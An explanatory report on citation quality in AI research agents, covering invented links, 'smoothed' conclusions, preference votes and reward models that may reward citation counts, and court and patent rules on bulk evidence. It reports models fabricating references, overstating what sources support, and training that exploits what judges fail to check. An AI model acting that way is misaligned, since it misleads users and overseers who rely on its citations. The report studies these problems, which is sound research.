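Onweller and colleagues also varied how much an agent could search by capping its tool calls (searches and similar actions) at seven levels from 2 to 150. The share of GPT-5.4's citations that were supported fell from 78.6 per cent with 2 calls to 45.9 per cent with 10 and 16.7 per cent with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent. The average fall was 42 percentage points, but the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 per cent.

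The researchers attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with more pages to combine mixes up which page each fact came from. That is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also write more ambitious claims, or claims that rest on several pages together, and a test that checks one source at a time would mark those down too. Singha Roy and colleagues partly checked the explanation with a different measure, of how far a report's conclusions go beyond its sources. Systems that cited more documents overstated more, though the correlation was weak (0.37) and could be chance. Within any one system, the number of documents cited made almost no difference (0.03). The experiment on search limits is better evidence of cause, because the researchers changed the limit themselves, but it covers only two models.

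### Do systems that cite more invent more links?

Rao and colleagues checked 221,111 links in two sets. The first contains 53,090 links from reports on 100 research questions. For this set, the paper gives results for ten systems, which produced 23,269 of the links. The second contains 168,021 links that three models produced on 2,177 questions from experts.

In the first set, the two deep research agents invented 10.7 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for eight ordinary models with web search. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which gave 113 links per report and invented 13.3 per cent of them. OpenAI's deep research agent gave 41 links per report and invented 3.5 per cent, a lower rate than six of the eight search models. One of those six, GPT-4o with search, gave about four links per answer and invented 8.8 per cent.

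The second set shows a similar pattern, although its rates count all dead links, including those to pages that once existed. GPT-5.1 had 46 links per question, of which 8.5 per cent were dead. The figures were 28 links and 9.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 11 links and 4.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For these three models, the researchers took the links from the search tools' records, which may include pages that the answers did not cite.

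Systems that cite more do not consistently invent a larger share of their links. Rao and colleagues suspect that system design matters more, such as whether an agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect the commercial systems to check. Even if the share stays the same, more links mean more invented ones to find. Gemini's agent invented about 15 links per report, and OpenAI's invented between one and two.

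### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in the DeepTRACE and link studies, and some newer models invent fewer references, at least in one narrow task. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a biomedical study in which seven agents had to find papers on calcium binding and extract data from them. Five of the agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented no citations. Even the best of the seven missed about half of the papers that experts had selected.

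The newest systems that researchers have measured still state conclusions that their sources don't fully support. In October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems for "smoothing", which means stating a conclusion more strongly or broadly than the cited documents as a whole warrant. One agent gathered evidence for each conclusion, another gathered evidence that contradicted or limited it, and an LLM judge scored the degree of smoothing from 1 to 5. On the largest set of questions, the judge gave a score of 3 or more, which the researchers call materially smoothed, to 27 per cent of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol, 29 per cent from GPT-5.6 Luna, 52 per cent from Claude Opus 5.5, 60 per cent from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 per cent from Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62 per cent of the judge's verdicts of 3 or more. They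 also can't be compared with the rates from Onweller and colleagues, who tested single citations rather than a report's main conclusions.

When the researchers gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match their claims to the evidence, materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. Either step alone reduced them much less.

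### Correct citations that take hours to check

All of these studies test whether citations are correct, but none is designed to measure how much work it takes to check them. DeepTRACE comes closest. It grew out of an earlier study in which users complained of the extra work needed to verify sources, and its 16 design recommendations include citing the exact place in a source. But DeepTRACE has no measure for that recommendation. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues explain that they left out user interface issues because these can't be scored directly from the answer, citations and source text. Software could still produce a rough score, since it can easily count the words in each cited document. One of DeepTRACE's measures, source necessity, does detect diffuse evidence, but none of them detects bulk evidence, and neither do citation precision and recall.

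In the DeepTRACE audit, answers from GPT-5 Deep Research, the best-supported system, averaged 142 statements and 1.4 citations per statement, or about 200 citations per answer. At 45 seconds for each quoted passage with its context, checking them all would take two and a half hours, even if every citation led straight to the right sentence.

The annotators for *Who is the Agent to Blame?* took far longer, about ten minutes per sentence. They were graduate students who had the sentence and the material behind it in front of them, but their task was harder than an ordinary reader's because they also had to classify the type of error. At their pace, checking 142 statements would take nearly 24 hours.

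## How training on preferences can reward the number of citations

Training on preferences is more likely to encourage useless citations if judges favour answers with more citations. Researchers have analysed thousands of real votes to see whether judges do, and their results conflict.

### How votes become scores

The usual tool for turning votes into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952. It gives each AI model a strength and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

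P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A has a 50 per cent chance of winning a vote if the two strengths are equal, 73 per cent if A's is higher by 1 and 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

Researchers can add answer features, such as length or number of citations, to the same formula. The gap becomes a − b + γd, where d is how far A's answer exceeds B's on the feature and γ is a coefficient that the software estimates from the votes. If two models are equally strong, A's answer leads by one unit, and γ is 0.27, A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.27), or about 57 per cent. A lead of two units would raise it to 63 per cent. A negative coefficient would push it below 50. The effect is smaller when one model is much stronger. With the same coefficient, a one-unit lead would raise a win rate of 80 per cent only to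 84.

Reward models commonly use this formula too, with a score for each answer instead of a strength for each AI model. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that people who collect votes often don't specify the criteria for a good answer, and rely on the reward model to learn them from the votes.

A coefficient is hard to interpret without its unit, which is usually not one citation. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) enters each feature as a "normalized difference" between the two answers. Normalising often means dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies. If the difference in citation counts between paired answers had a standard deviation of six, one unit would then be six citations. Hou and colleagues explicitly use standard deviations, but report changes in the win rate instead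 of coefficients. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares its coefficients directly with those from *Search Arena*, which makes sense only if the units match. Even then, one standard deviation may be a different number of citations on each site.

### Votes from the public

Search Arena was a section of the Chatbot Arena website where visitors asked a question, read answers from two anonymous models with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred. Over seven weeks from March 2025, 11,650 people in 136 countries held 24,069 conversations and cast 12,652 votes on 13 models. They asked for a simple fact in only about a fifth of their questions. The rest were requests for things like analysis, recommendations or help with a problem. Experts who judged 100 of the same pairs of answers agreed with the original voter 68 per cent of the time, excluding ties.

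The coefficient for citation count was 0.209, so an answer one unit higher on this measure would win about 55 per cent of votes against an otherwise equal answer. The effect was largest for requests for analysis and too small to detect for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, which corresponds to 58 per cent of votes.

Miroyan and colleagues then downloaded more than 20,000 web documents cited in 780 conversations to check whether the citations supported their claims. An LLM compared each claim with its cited page and labelled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no detectable effect. The researchers concluded that users do not distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones. When they read some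 of the irrelevant cases, they found loosely related sources, invented connections and inferences that departed slightly from the source. A voter would have to read the cited page to notice most of these problems.

The two coefficients are nearly equal, but they may use different units, so one irrelevant citation may win more or fewer votes than one supporting citation. If a unit were six supporting citations but three irrelevant ones, each irrelevant citation would be worth nearly twice as much as a supporting one. With the units swapped, it would be worth about half as much.

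Answer length may also explain part of the result. An answer that makes more claims will tend to have more supporting and irrelevant citations, and voters liked long answers. The analysis of these citations does not appear to hold length constant. The labels are also rough, because the LLM judged each page separately and had no label for partial support.

Even so, if voters had noticed irrelevant citations and minded them, the coefficient should have been negative, but it was clearly positive. Training a reward model on these votes would do little to discourage irrelevant citations.

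### Votes from researchers

SciArena is a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Its first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training in the task. For each question, the site retrieves 30 extracts from papers and gives the same ones to two models, which write answers with citations. Another model then removes decorative formatting and moves the citations to the ends of sentences. Zhao and colleagues collected 20,832 votes. In a check on 400 of the pairs of answers, a second expert agreed with the first 82 per cent of the time.

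These voters responded to whether the citations were right but barely to how many there were. The table shows the coefficients from both sites as win rates for an answer that is one unit ahead of an otherwise equal rival.

| What the answer has more of | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of any kind | 55% | 51% |
| Supporting citations | 57% | 54% |
| Irrelevant citations | 57% | 46% (includes contradicting citations) |

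The SciArena figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from 3,000 votes, with OpenAI's o4-mini model as the labeller.

Hou and colleagues later reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons in which both answers had citations and the voter picked a winner. They used a more elaborate relative of the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the effects of several features at once and lets them vary between models, subjects and types of question. They also separated the number of citations from the diversity of the sources, which they measured as entropy:

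diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites eight sources once each has a diversity of 3. Citing each of them twice doubles the citations to 16 but leaves the diversity at 3, while citing 16 different sources once each raises it to 4.

Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's win rate by 3.5 percentage points, while increasing diversity by one standard deviation raised it by 1.8 points. The diversity estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.5. Length made no detectable difference, and material that the other answer lacked raised the win rate by 4.2 points.

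The fall of 3.5 points comes from comparing answers with equally diverse sources, so the extra citations are largely repeats of sources the answer has already cited. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers dislike long lists of sources. An answer that adds twelve new sources increases both its number of citations and the diversity of its sources, which have opposite effects. If both rose by one standard deviation, the net loss would be about 1.8 points, which is small.

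The researchers found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a set of science questions with 169 usable comparisons by annotators with PhD-level expertise. More citations lowered the win rate by 6.5 points and more diversity raised it by 11.7. Annotators also penalised answers whose citation numbers did not match their reference lists. This evidence is weaker because every comparison was between the same two models, so a preference for one model for some other reason could look like a preference for the way it cites.

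### Why the results conflict

Zhao and Hou both analysed votes from the same site, but Zhao found a slightly positive coefficient for citation count, at 0.039, while Hou found a 3.5-point fall, which corresponds to a coefficient of roughly −0.14. The voters' expertise, their access to the sources and the way the site retrieved papers were the same in both analyses, so the difference must come from the choice of votes or the statistical controls. The controls are the likelier explanation, because holding diversity constant changes the question from whether voters like more citations to something close to whether they like repeated citations.

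The same controls might shrink or reverse the effect in Search Arena. Both sets of votes are public, so researchers could check by running Hou's analysis on Search Arena. The claim that ordinary users prefer more citations currently rests on an analysis that did not separate new sources from repeated ones.

Retrieval may also inflate the Search Arena result. Models on SciArena work from the same extracts, but each model on Search Arena ran its own searches, so an answer with more citations may have come from a more successful search. Perplexity's Sonar Pro model won 63.9 per cent of its Search Arena contests when set to retrieve a lot of web content and 57.6 per cent at the medium setting. The Bradley-Terry model gives each version its own strength, which should account for the average difference between them but cannot account for differences from one question to the next. A voter who ignored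 the citations and chose the better-informed answer could therefore seem to favour citations.

This explanation works less well for irrelevant citations, where expertise is a more plausible explanation. A hydrologist may know that a certain paper doesn't cover leaking pipes and reject the citation without opening it, which a member of the public who sees an unfamiliar web address can't do. But the two studies also defined bad citations differently. Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, and contradictions may account for some of the negative coefficient.

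Access to sources probably matters less than the effort needed to check them. According to Hou and colleagues, annotators in both SciArena and ResearchQA could consult the cited sources. Visitors to Search Arena could also look up the public web pages its answers cited, but they might have to read a long page to check one claim. None of these analyses accounts for whether voters opened any of the sources.

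All three analyses also count citations per answer rather than per claim. An answer with twelve links on one sentence gets the same count as an answer with one link on each of twelve sentences, even though the first is diffuse and the second may be easy to check. The votes therefore can't show directly whether people reward diffuse evidence.

### Language models as judges

Human votes on long answers are expensive, so developers often use LLM judges instead, though these are an imperfect substitute. Zhao and colleagues asked various models to predict 2,000 of the researchers' votes, and the best, OpenAI's o3, was right 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

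Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena comparisons to four open models, none of which could access the cited papers. The table shows how many percentage points the win rate changed for each standard deviation. The figures in brackets could be due to chance.

| Judge | More diverse sources | More citations | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
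| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 |
| Skywork Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) |

All four judges rewarded diverse sources about three to four times as strongly as the researchers did, although the judges could not tell whether the sources supported anything. They differed in how they weighed the number of citations. Skywork is the most relevant to training because it is the only one of the four trained as a reward model. It strongly penalised extra citations, which counts against the simple idea that reward models reward citations in bulk. But it also rewarded diversity, so it would probably score an answer with twelve different links higher than one with the same link twelve times. On the much smaller ResearchQA set, citation count had no clear effect on any of the four judges' preferences.

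The researchers also tampered with the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. Changing the publication years or scrambling the words in the titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Shuffling the web links so that they no longer matched the titles lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was statistically clear for just two judges. Someone reading the answer can see that a title is scrambled, but may have to open a link to notice that it is misplaced.

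Invented references can also change which answer an LLM judge chooses. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six LLM judges, all now old models, choose between pairs of answers, then added a made-up reference to one answer and asked again. ChatGPT made the same choice 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent when the comparison was repeated unchanged. For GPT-4-Turbo the figures were 84.6 and 85.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 150 pairs. Invented quotations and book references had more influence than invented web addresses. The measure counts every changed choice, whichever answer gained from it, but in the cases that Ye and colleagues examined closely, the judge openly favoured the answer with the fake reference.

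A more recent experiment suggests that references do not always make a model more trusting. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) built the AuthorityBench test by pairing true and false claims with real or invented references, then recorded how often seven models gave a false response. Adding an invented reference to a true claim raised every model's error rate by 3 to 22 percentage points. Adding one to a false claim made three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, less likely to make an error, and another three more likely.

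The first three models may have become more likely to reject any claim that came with a reference, which would make them better at rejecting false claims but worse at accepting true ones. The experiment tested single claims, so it does not show which of two answers the models would prefer. It does suggest that developers can't assume references push every LLM judge in the same direction.

### From votes to trained models

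None of these studies trained a model on the judgments and then counted its citations. They show what judges reward, but a model trained on those judgments might still not learn to cite in bulk. For that to happen, the reward model would have to learn the preference, and the model in training would have to learn that extra citations raise its score. Developers could also block the effect with a separate reward for accurate citations.

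Small preferences can matter in training because a model can learn to use much more of a feature than voters have seen. With Search Arena's coefficient of 0.209, an answer one unit ahead on citations wins 55 per cent of votes. If the effect stayed the same at every level, an answer five units ahead would win 74 per cent. It probably would not, since readers may tire of an answer crowded with links. A reward model can fail to learn this if the votes it was trained on include few such answers.

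Votes can also reward citations without any training, because developers use votes to rank models. When Miroyan and colleagues adjusted for length, number of citations and types of source all at once, the scores of the Search Arena models moved closer together, especially those of Perplexity's three best models. A developer who uses this ranking to choose between versions of a product could end up with the one that writes and cites more. But better answers may also be longer and have more citations, so the adjustment may have removed some real differences in quality.

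There is better evidence that training can exploit what judges fail to check. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked LLM judges to rate answers on style, correctness and other criteria as well as overall. The overall ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the style ratings and 0.88 with the correctness ratings. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered a model's score by 13 per cent, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96 per cent.

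The researchers then trained three versions of a small Llama model on preference data. One version's score from the LLM judge rose from 18.0 to 40.8, but its score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The other two also scored higher with the judge and slightly lower on world knowledge. Feuer and colleagues caution that different preference data might have had a different effect.

The closest precedent with human judges is the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training made wrong answers more convincing. Its question-answering reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, the website that later hosted Search Arena. This makes it more plausible that training on Search Arena votes would produce unhelpful citations, but Wen's models answered questions about a passage they were given and did not search the web or choose how many pages to cite.

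Later work has measured in much more detail how judges respond to citations, but no published experiment appears to have repeated the training step to measure its effect on citations. Miroyan and colleagues suggest using the votes they collected to train reward models, perhaps combined with objective measures such as whether citations support their claims. Researchers could test the effect directly by training one copy of a model on the votes as they stand and another on pairs of answers with equal numbers of citations. If the first copy then attached more sources to each claim than the second, without supporting more of its claims, the votes would be the likely cause.

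## How courts and patent offices deal with unlocated and bulk evidence

Judges and patent examiners had to deal with unlocated evidence long before AI systems began to produce it. They have little time, and the people who submit documents usually know better than they do where the supporting passages are. US courts and the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) use three methods to handle this problem.

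| Device | What triggers it | Who has to search | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinpoint rules for court filings | A party states a fact | The party that states it | The judge may disregard that party's version of the facts |
| Rules on handing over documents | A party answers an opponent's request for documents | The recipient, with the help of labels or the original filing order | The court orders the sender to do it again |
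| Fees for long reference lists | A patent applicant lists more than 50 references | The examiner, partly at the applicant's expense | The examiner does not consider the list |

### Pinpoint citations in court

Many US civil cases end in summary judgment, in which a judge decides the case without a trial because the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. Under Rule 56(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party who says a fact is or is not in dispute must support this by "citing to particular parts of materials in the record". The record is the evidence filed in the case, such as documents, sworn statements and depositions (transcripts of sworn questioning before trial). The judge need consider only what the parties cite, but may look at other material in the record. Local rules can be more specific. The District of Oregon's *LR 56-1 Motion for Summary Judgment*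 requires citations "by page and line as appropriate".

Rule 28 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure similarly requires an appellate brief to cite the record for its facts. The brief's arguments must cite both legal authorities and the parts of the record they rely on.

Wonda Day's case shows what can happen to a party who cites a whole document. Day, a part-time customer service representative, sued the Northern Indiana Public Service Company for race, sex and religious discrimination. She complained, among other things, that it had refused her a day's holiday on 21 December 1992. The company answered that other employees had asked for that day first. To contest the company's account, her lawyer gave the trial judge a narrative whose only citation was to an entire deposition.

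In *Wonda Day v. Northern Indiana Public Service Corp*, the trial court had its own rule requiring citations to the record. The judge held that the rule was meant to help judges find the facts readily, and that citing a whole deposition defeated this purpose (Easterbrook, 1999). The judge therefore treated the company's version of the facts as uncontested, and Day lost.

The trial judge did not have to search the deposition to establish that it failed to support her. Easterbrook, who wrote the decision for the Seventh Circuit (a federal appeals court in Chicago), accepted that a proper reply might have undermined the company's explanations. The default saves the judge a search but may lead the judge to reject a true claim.

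Day's lawyer did much the same thing on appeal. The first six pages of his eight-and-a-half-page statement of facts did not cite the record. He argued that the record was so short that the judges could find things without help. Easterbrook replied that this was an argument for a different rule, perhaps one that exempted records of under 100 pages, and did not excuse ignoring the existing one. The lawyer also feared that adding citations would look like an admission that he should have supplied them earlier. Easterbrook pointed out that the lawyer could have added them while arguing that they were unnecessary.

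The appeals court upheld the judgment, publicly reprimanded the lawyer and fined him $500, payable to the company. The fine was small because the poor brief had probably saved the company legal fees. The court reprimanded him because it had warned him about another deficient brief a few weeks before he filed this one. The judges declined to strike the brief, partly because a corrected version would have meant a new round of briefs and more expense for everyone.

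The First Circuit went further in *Laura Rodríguez-Machado v. Eric K. Shinseki* (2012), where it permanently dismissed an age-discrimination appeal whose opening brief gave no specific citations to the record and hardly any legal argument. The judges said that without such citations they would have to take the plaintiff's word or search the record themselves, and that doing her work would take time from litigants who had followed the rules. They added that occasional small mistakes do not usually warrant dismissal.

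Judges often justify these decisions with a line from the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. James C. Dunkel* (1991): "Judges are not like pigs, hunting for truffles buried in briefs." The line originally concerned an argument made in one unreasoned paragraph of a brief, not a missing page number. That flaw did not decide the case, because the government had failed to object to it when the case was before the Supreme Court. The appeals court held that the objection came too late and gave Dunkel a new trial.

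### Documents handed over in bulk

Before a trial, each side can demand documents from the other in a process called discovery. The party that hands them over is not using them to prove anything, and may not know which facts its opponent hopes to find. Pinpoint citations would therefore make little sense, and the recipient does most of the searching.

Rule 34(b)(2)(E) of the civil rules is meant to make that search manageable. A party must either hand over documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business or label them to match the categories in the request. If the request doesn't specify a format for electronic files, the party must produce them in the form in which it ordinarily keeps them or in another reasonably usable form.

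Grewal (2014), in *Venture Corporation Ltd. v. James P. Barrett*, applied this rule to a dispute over who owned three patents. Two Venture companies had sent Barrett about 41,000 pages on a flash drive and by email, in folders with no index or indication of whose files they were. One person would need about 850 hours, or 21 working weeks, to read them at 300 words a page and 240 words a minute.

The companies said that Barrett had agreed to accept the documents in bulk, which he denied. Grewal, a magistrate judge in California, held that such an agreement could settle only the file format. The companies would still have had to label the documents or keep them in their usual order, and to prove they had done so. He gave them 21 days to organise and label every document or to supply details such as whose files each one came from. Either way, they had to provide searchable text. But he refused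 to make them pay Barrett's costs, because Barrett had wrongly insisted that the rule always required labels and had been slow to bring his complaint to court.

Even after this order, Barrett would have to find the useful pages himself. He could at least start with the files of the employees most likely to have them.

A party can also deliver a large volume of documents without bad intent. In a suit against the Minnesota Department of Human Services, the plaintiffs asked for documents going back to 2009. The department delivered 169,476 of them, about 2.6 million pages, 38 days before the deadline for questioning witnesses. At the reading speed used above, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 27 years to read them.

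In *Murphy et al v. Minnesota Department of Human Services et al*, Magistrate Judge Thorson (2018) refused the plaintiffs' request for sanctions. She would not call the delivery a "document dump" because she saw no evidence that the department had meant to mix irrelevant documents with relevant ones, and the documents appeared to match what the plaintiffs had requested. She blamed both sides for the surprise, since the plaintiffs could have asked how many documents to expect and the department could have warned them. The department had also agreed to send a smaller set without duplicates or documents from before 2016.

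The department's lack of bad intent helped it because the plaintiffs wanted the court to punish it. But Grewal could order the Venture companies to organize their documents without deciding whether they had meant to hide anything. A rule that doesn't depend on intent suits AI systems better, because they too can produce bulk evidence without meaning to hide anything.

### A price on long reference lists

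Patent applicants must tell the USPTO about earlier patents and publications they know of that could affect whether their invention can be patented. They list these in an information disclosure statement, and an examiner must consider each item. No rule limits the length of the list.

Since 19 January 2025, the office has charged for long lists. The USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) gives the fees and the share of applications in each band:

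| References listed in one application | Total fee | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | none | 87% |
| 51 to 100 | $200 | 5% |
| 101 to 200 | $500 | 4% |
| More than 200 | $800 | 4% |

The count covers the whole application, so applicants can't avoid the fee by splitting a list. An item listed twice counts twice. According to the USPTO's *Quick Reference Guide to the Information Disclosure Statement (IDS) Size Fee*, if the applicant doesn't pay the fee due or doesn't state which fee applies, the office keeps the list on file but does not consider it.

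The office's main reason is cost. It gives examiners about 80,000 extra hours a year to deal with long lists, at a cost of $10 million. Most of this money has come from fees on patents whose applications had no such lists. The office also says long lists often contain irrelevant or repetitive material, and hopes that some applicants will now filter it out.

These figures imply a cost of $125 an hour, so the top fee of $800 pays for less than six and a half hours of an examiner's time. For a list of 1,000 references, that is 23 seconds each. The fee stops rising at 201 references, so an applicant who lists 1,000 pays no more than one who lists 201. The fee depends on the number of items, not pages, so a 2,000-page manual costs an applicant no more than a two-page article.

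In 2006 the office proposed requiring applicants who listed more than 20 references to explain the references' relevance, which would have been closer to a pinpoint rule. It dropped the plan and gave examiners more time instead. It now encourages, but does not require, applicants with long lists to highlight the most significant documents.

Some commenters on the fee argued that Congress should instead reform the law on inequitable conduct, which lets a court refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant deliberately withheld important information from the patent office. A cautious applicant will list everything, because leaving out one reference may put the whole patent at risk, while adding a hundred useless ones costs at most a few hundred dollars.

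The office replied that legislation was outside the scope of its rule. It added that the duty to disclose does not cover irrelevant or marginal documents. The courts are even less demanding, since they count information as important only if the office would have refused the patent claim had it known about the information. But applicants cannot be sure how a court will judge a reference years later, so they still have a reason to include it.

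Other commenters thought search software could pick out the relevant references for the examiner. The office was already developing AI search tools, but said examiners would still need to consider what applicants cite.

### When a reference is one of a thousand

Listing a damaging reference can help an applicant later. Competitors can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the USPTO, to cancel a patent because of earlier inventions, but the Board may decline to hear the challenge if the office has already seen the same evidence. An applicant could therefore put a damaging reference in the middle of a huge list and, years later, point out that the examiner had seen it.

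The Board faced such a list when two companies challenged a patent on an electrically powered smoking device. The applicant had listed more than 1,000 references, over 40 times the typical number. The examiner initialled the list to show that he had considered it, but also asked the applicant to identify any reference, or part of one, that deserved particular attention. The applicant did not respond. The Board at first declined to hear the challenge because the references had been on the list.

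In *Ecto World, LLC and SV3, LLC v. RAI Strategic Holdings, Inc*, Stewart (2025), then the office's acting director, set that decision aside and told the Board to take account of the length of the list and the applicant's silence. But the ruling requires challengers to explain how the examiner went wrong. These challengers had made only general statements about the strength of their case, and Stewart used the line about truffles to reject their suggestion that the Board should have searched the petition for a better argument.

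The Board reconsidered the matter a month later in the second *Ecto World, LLC and SV3, LLC v. RAI Strategic Holdings, Inc* decision. Kokoski (2025) found no evidence beyond the initials that the examiner had actually considered the four references at issue. The patent owner argued that the same examiner had handled related applications since 2006 and knew the references well. Kokoski answered that the applicant must then have known them too, and should have pointed them out when asked. According to the challengers, the owner had relied on one of the four in at least six petitions it had filed earlier.

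The Board still declined to hear the challengers' case, but for a different reason. The US International Trade Commission was already well advanced in examining the same patent.

The ruling may affect few other patents. Crouch (2025), in *An IDS is Now the Best Defense Against IPRs*, reads it as a narrow exception for "mega-IDSs", or enormous disclosure statements. *USPTO Director Clarifies Burden on IPR Petitioners Relying on Prior Art* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the office had not specified how many references would be unreasonable. A reference in a list of ordinary length still helps to protect the patent unless a challenger can explain the examiner's error.

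### Certifying and linking AI citations

The newest court rules on citations address a different problem, sources that do not exist. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), anyone who signs a court filing in the state, with or without a lawyer, vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". This amendment to rule 2.515 took effect on 15 June 2026. A court can punish a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer a chance to respond. The judges explained that AI tools can invent plausible authorities, and that they wanted one statewide rule to replace the varied disclosures and certificates local courts had begun to require.

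The National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) argues that requiring certificates from lawyers does not stop them from citing invented authorities. At least 300 judges had adopted orders on AI use, but the number of reported cases of lawyers submitting invented authorities still rose above 716. Lawyers already vouch for their legal claims when they sign a filing, so another certificate adds only paperwork. The article proposes that lawyers link every legal citation to an official source or a reputable database. A lawyer who tries to link to an invented case will find that it is missing before the judge does, and the judge no longer has to look up each authority by hand.

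Neither rule requires anyone to say where in a source the support appears. Suppose a lawyer cites an 80-page judgment for a point made on page 63 but gives no page number. The judgment is real, its name and date are correct, and the link works, but the judge still has to find the passage. The proposed rule requires standard citation form, which has a place for a page number, but it does not separately require one.

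A working link also doesn't show that the source supports the claim, as Onweller and colleagues found for AI systems. The article concedes that lawyers could still misrepresent real cases.

### What carries over to AI training

The default that decided Day's case could work well in AI training. Developers could tell raters to treat a claim as unsupported unless the answer identifies the supporting passage, or build the same default into the formula that calculates the model's reward. A rater would then never have to spend four hours establishing that a 200-page report doesn't support a claim. Training would also encourage the model to give the page number if it had the right page open when it wrote the answer.

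This default does less harm in training than in court. Day may have had a good case and lost it through her lawyer's mistake, whereas a model that loses credit for a true claim can learn to locate the passage next time. But the model might also learn to attach a page number to every claim whether or not the page supports it, so overseers would still have to read at least a sample of the cited passages.

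The patent fees suggest how a penalty for citing too much could fail. An evaluator who marks answers down for missing sources but not for useless ones gives a model the same reason to over-cite as a cautious patent applicant has. Penalizing each extra source would counter this, but if the penalty stopped rising after a certain number, the model could add more sources without losing any more marks. A penalty based on the number of sources would also not discourage a model from citing a single 200-page report.

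These rules work in court partly because the parties oppose each other. When the judge disregarded Day's version of the facts, the judge could use the company's version instead. The company also had good reason to look for missing citations and misread passages. A person reading an AI answer usually has no opponent to do this for them, unless a developer has a second AI system look for faults in the first.

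Lawyers also have a reputation and a licence to lose, so the risk of being caught once can make them careful in every case. A model has neither, and training discourages a bad citation only if the overseer or the reward model gives it a lower score.

A court also works from a fixed record, so the judge and both parties have the same pages. A fact with no support in that record generally does not count. AI systems often cite web pages, which may have no page numbers and can change or disappear after the system has answered. A claim that the cited pages do not support may also still be true, with evidence for it elsewhere. Developers can reduce this difference by saving a copy of each source as the model received it, so that an overseer who follows a citation finds the same words in the same place.

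## Citing the exact passage

A language model often cannot identify which sentences its own answer came from. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested three models that are now old. They gave each model a document, a question and the answer, and asked which sentences the answer came from. They then repeated the question with only those sentences as the source. This produced the original answer in an average of 53 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on which model had picked the sentences.

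Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the usual order by having the model pick its evidence before it writes. They call the result locally attributable text. The citations for each generated sentence must point to short spans of the source, sometimes only part of a sentence, and leave out everything irrelevant. Together, those spans must support the whole generated sentence.

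To meet both requirements, the model has to cite the shortest passage that still establishes the claim. Citing the entire 200-page report would cover the claim about the leaks but is too long, while citing only the figure "18 per cent" is short but doesn't establish the claim.

### Choosing the evidence first

The method has three steps:

1. The model reads the documents and copies out the spans it wants to use. Software looks for each span in the documents and drops any it cannot find.
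2. The model sorts the spans into groups, one for each planned sentence, and puts the groups in order.
3. The model writes one sentence from each group. It can see the sentences it has already written, which helps the text read smoothly.

Each group then serves as the citation for its sentence, so nobody has to search for support afterwards. In the leak example, one group might hold the 2019 figure from one page and the 2023 figure from another, and the sentence about the 18 per cent fall would cite both passages. The software check in the first step keeps out invented quotations, but it can't stop the model from adding something in the third step that the spans don't contain.

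Slobodkin and colleagues tried this with an early version of Google's Gemini on two tasks, summarising several documents and answering questions from them. They tested a version of the method that merges the second and third steps, and for comparison had the same model cite whole documents by number. Paid annotators then checked whether the citations fully supported each sentence.

| Task | What the model cited | Cited text per sentence | Time to check | Fully supported |
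|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Whole documents | 844 tokens | 47 seconds | 89.3% |
| Summaries | Chosen spans | 75 tokens | 22 seconds | 79.9% |
| Answers | Whole documents | 2,153 tokens | 59 seconds | 87.6% |
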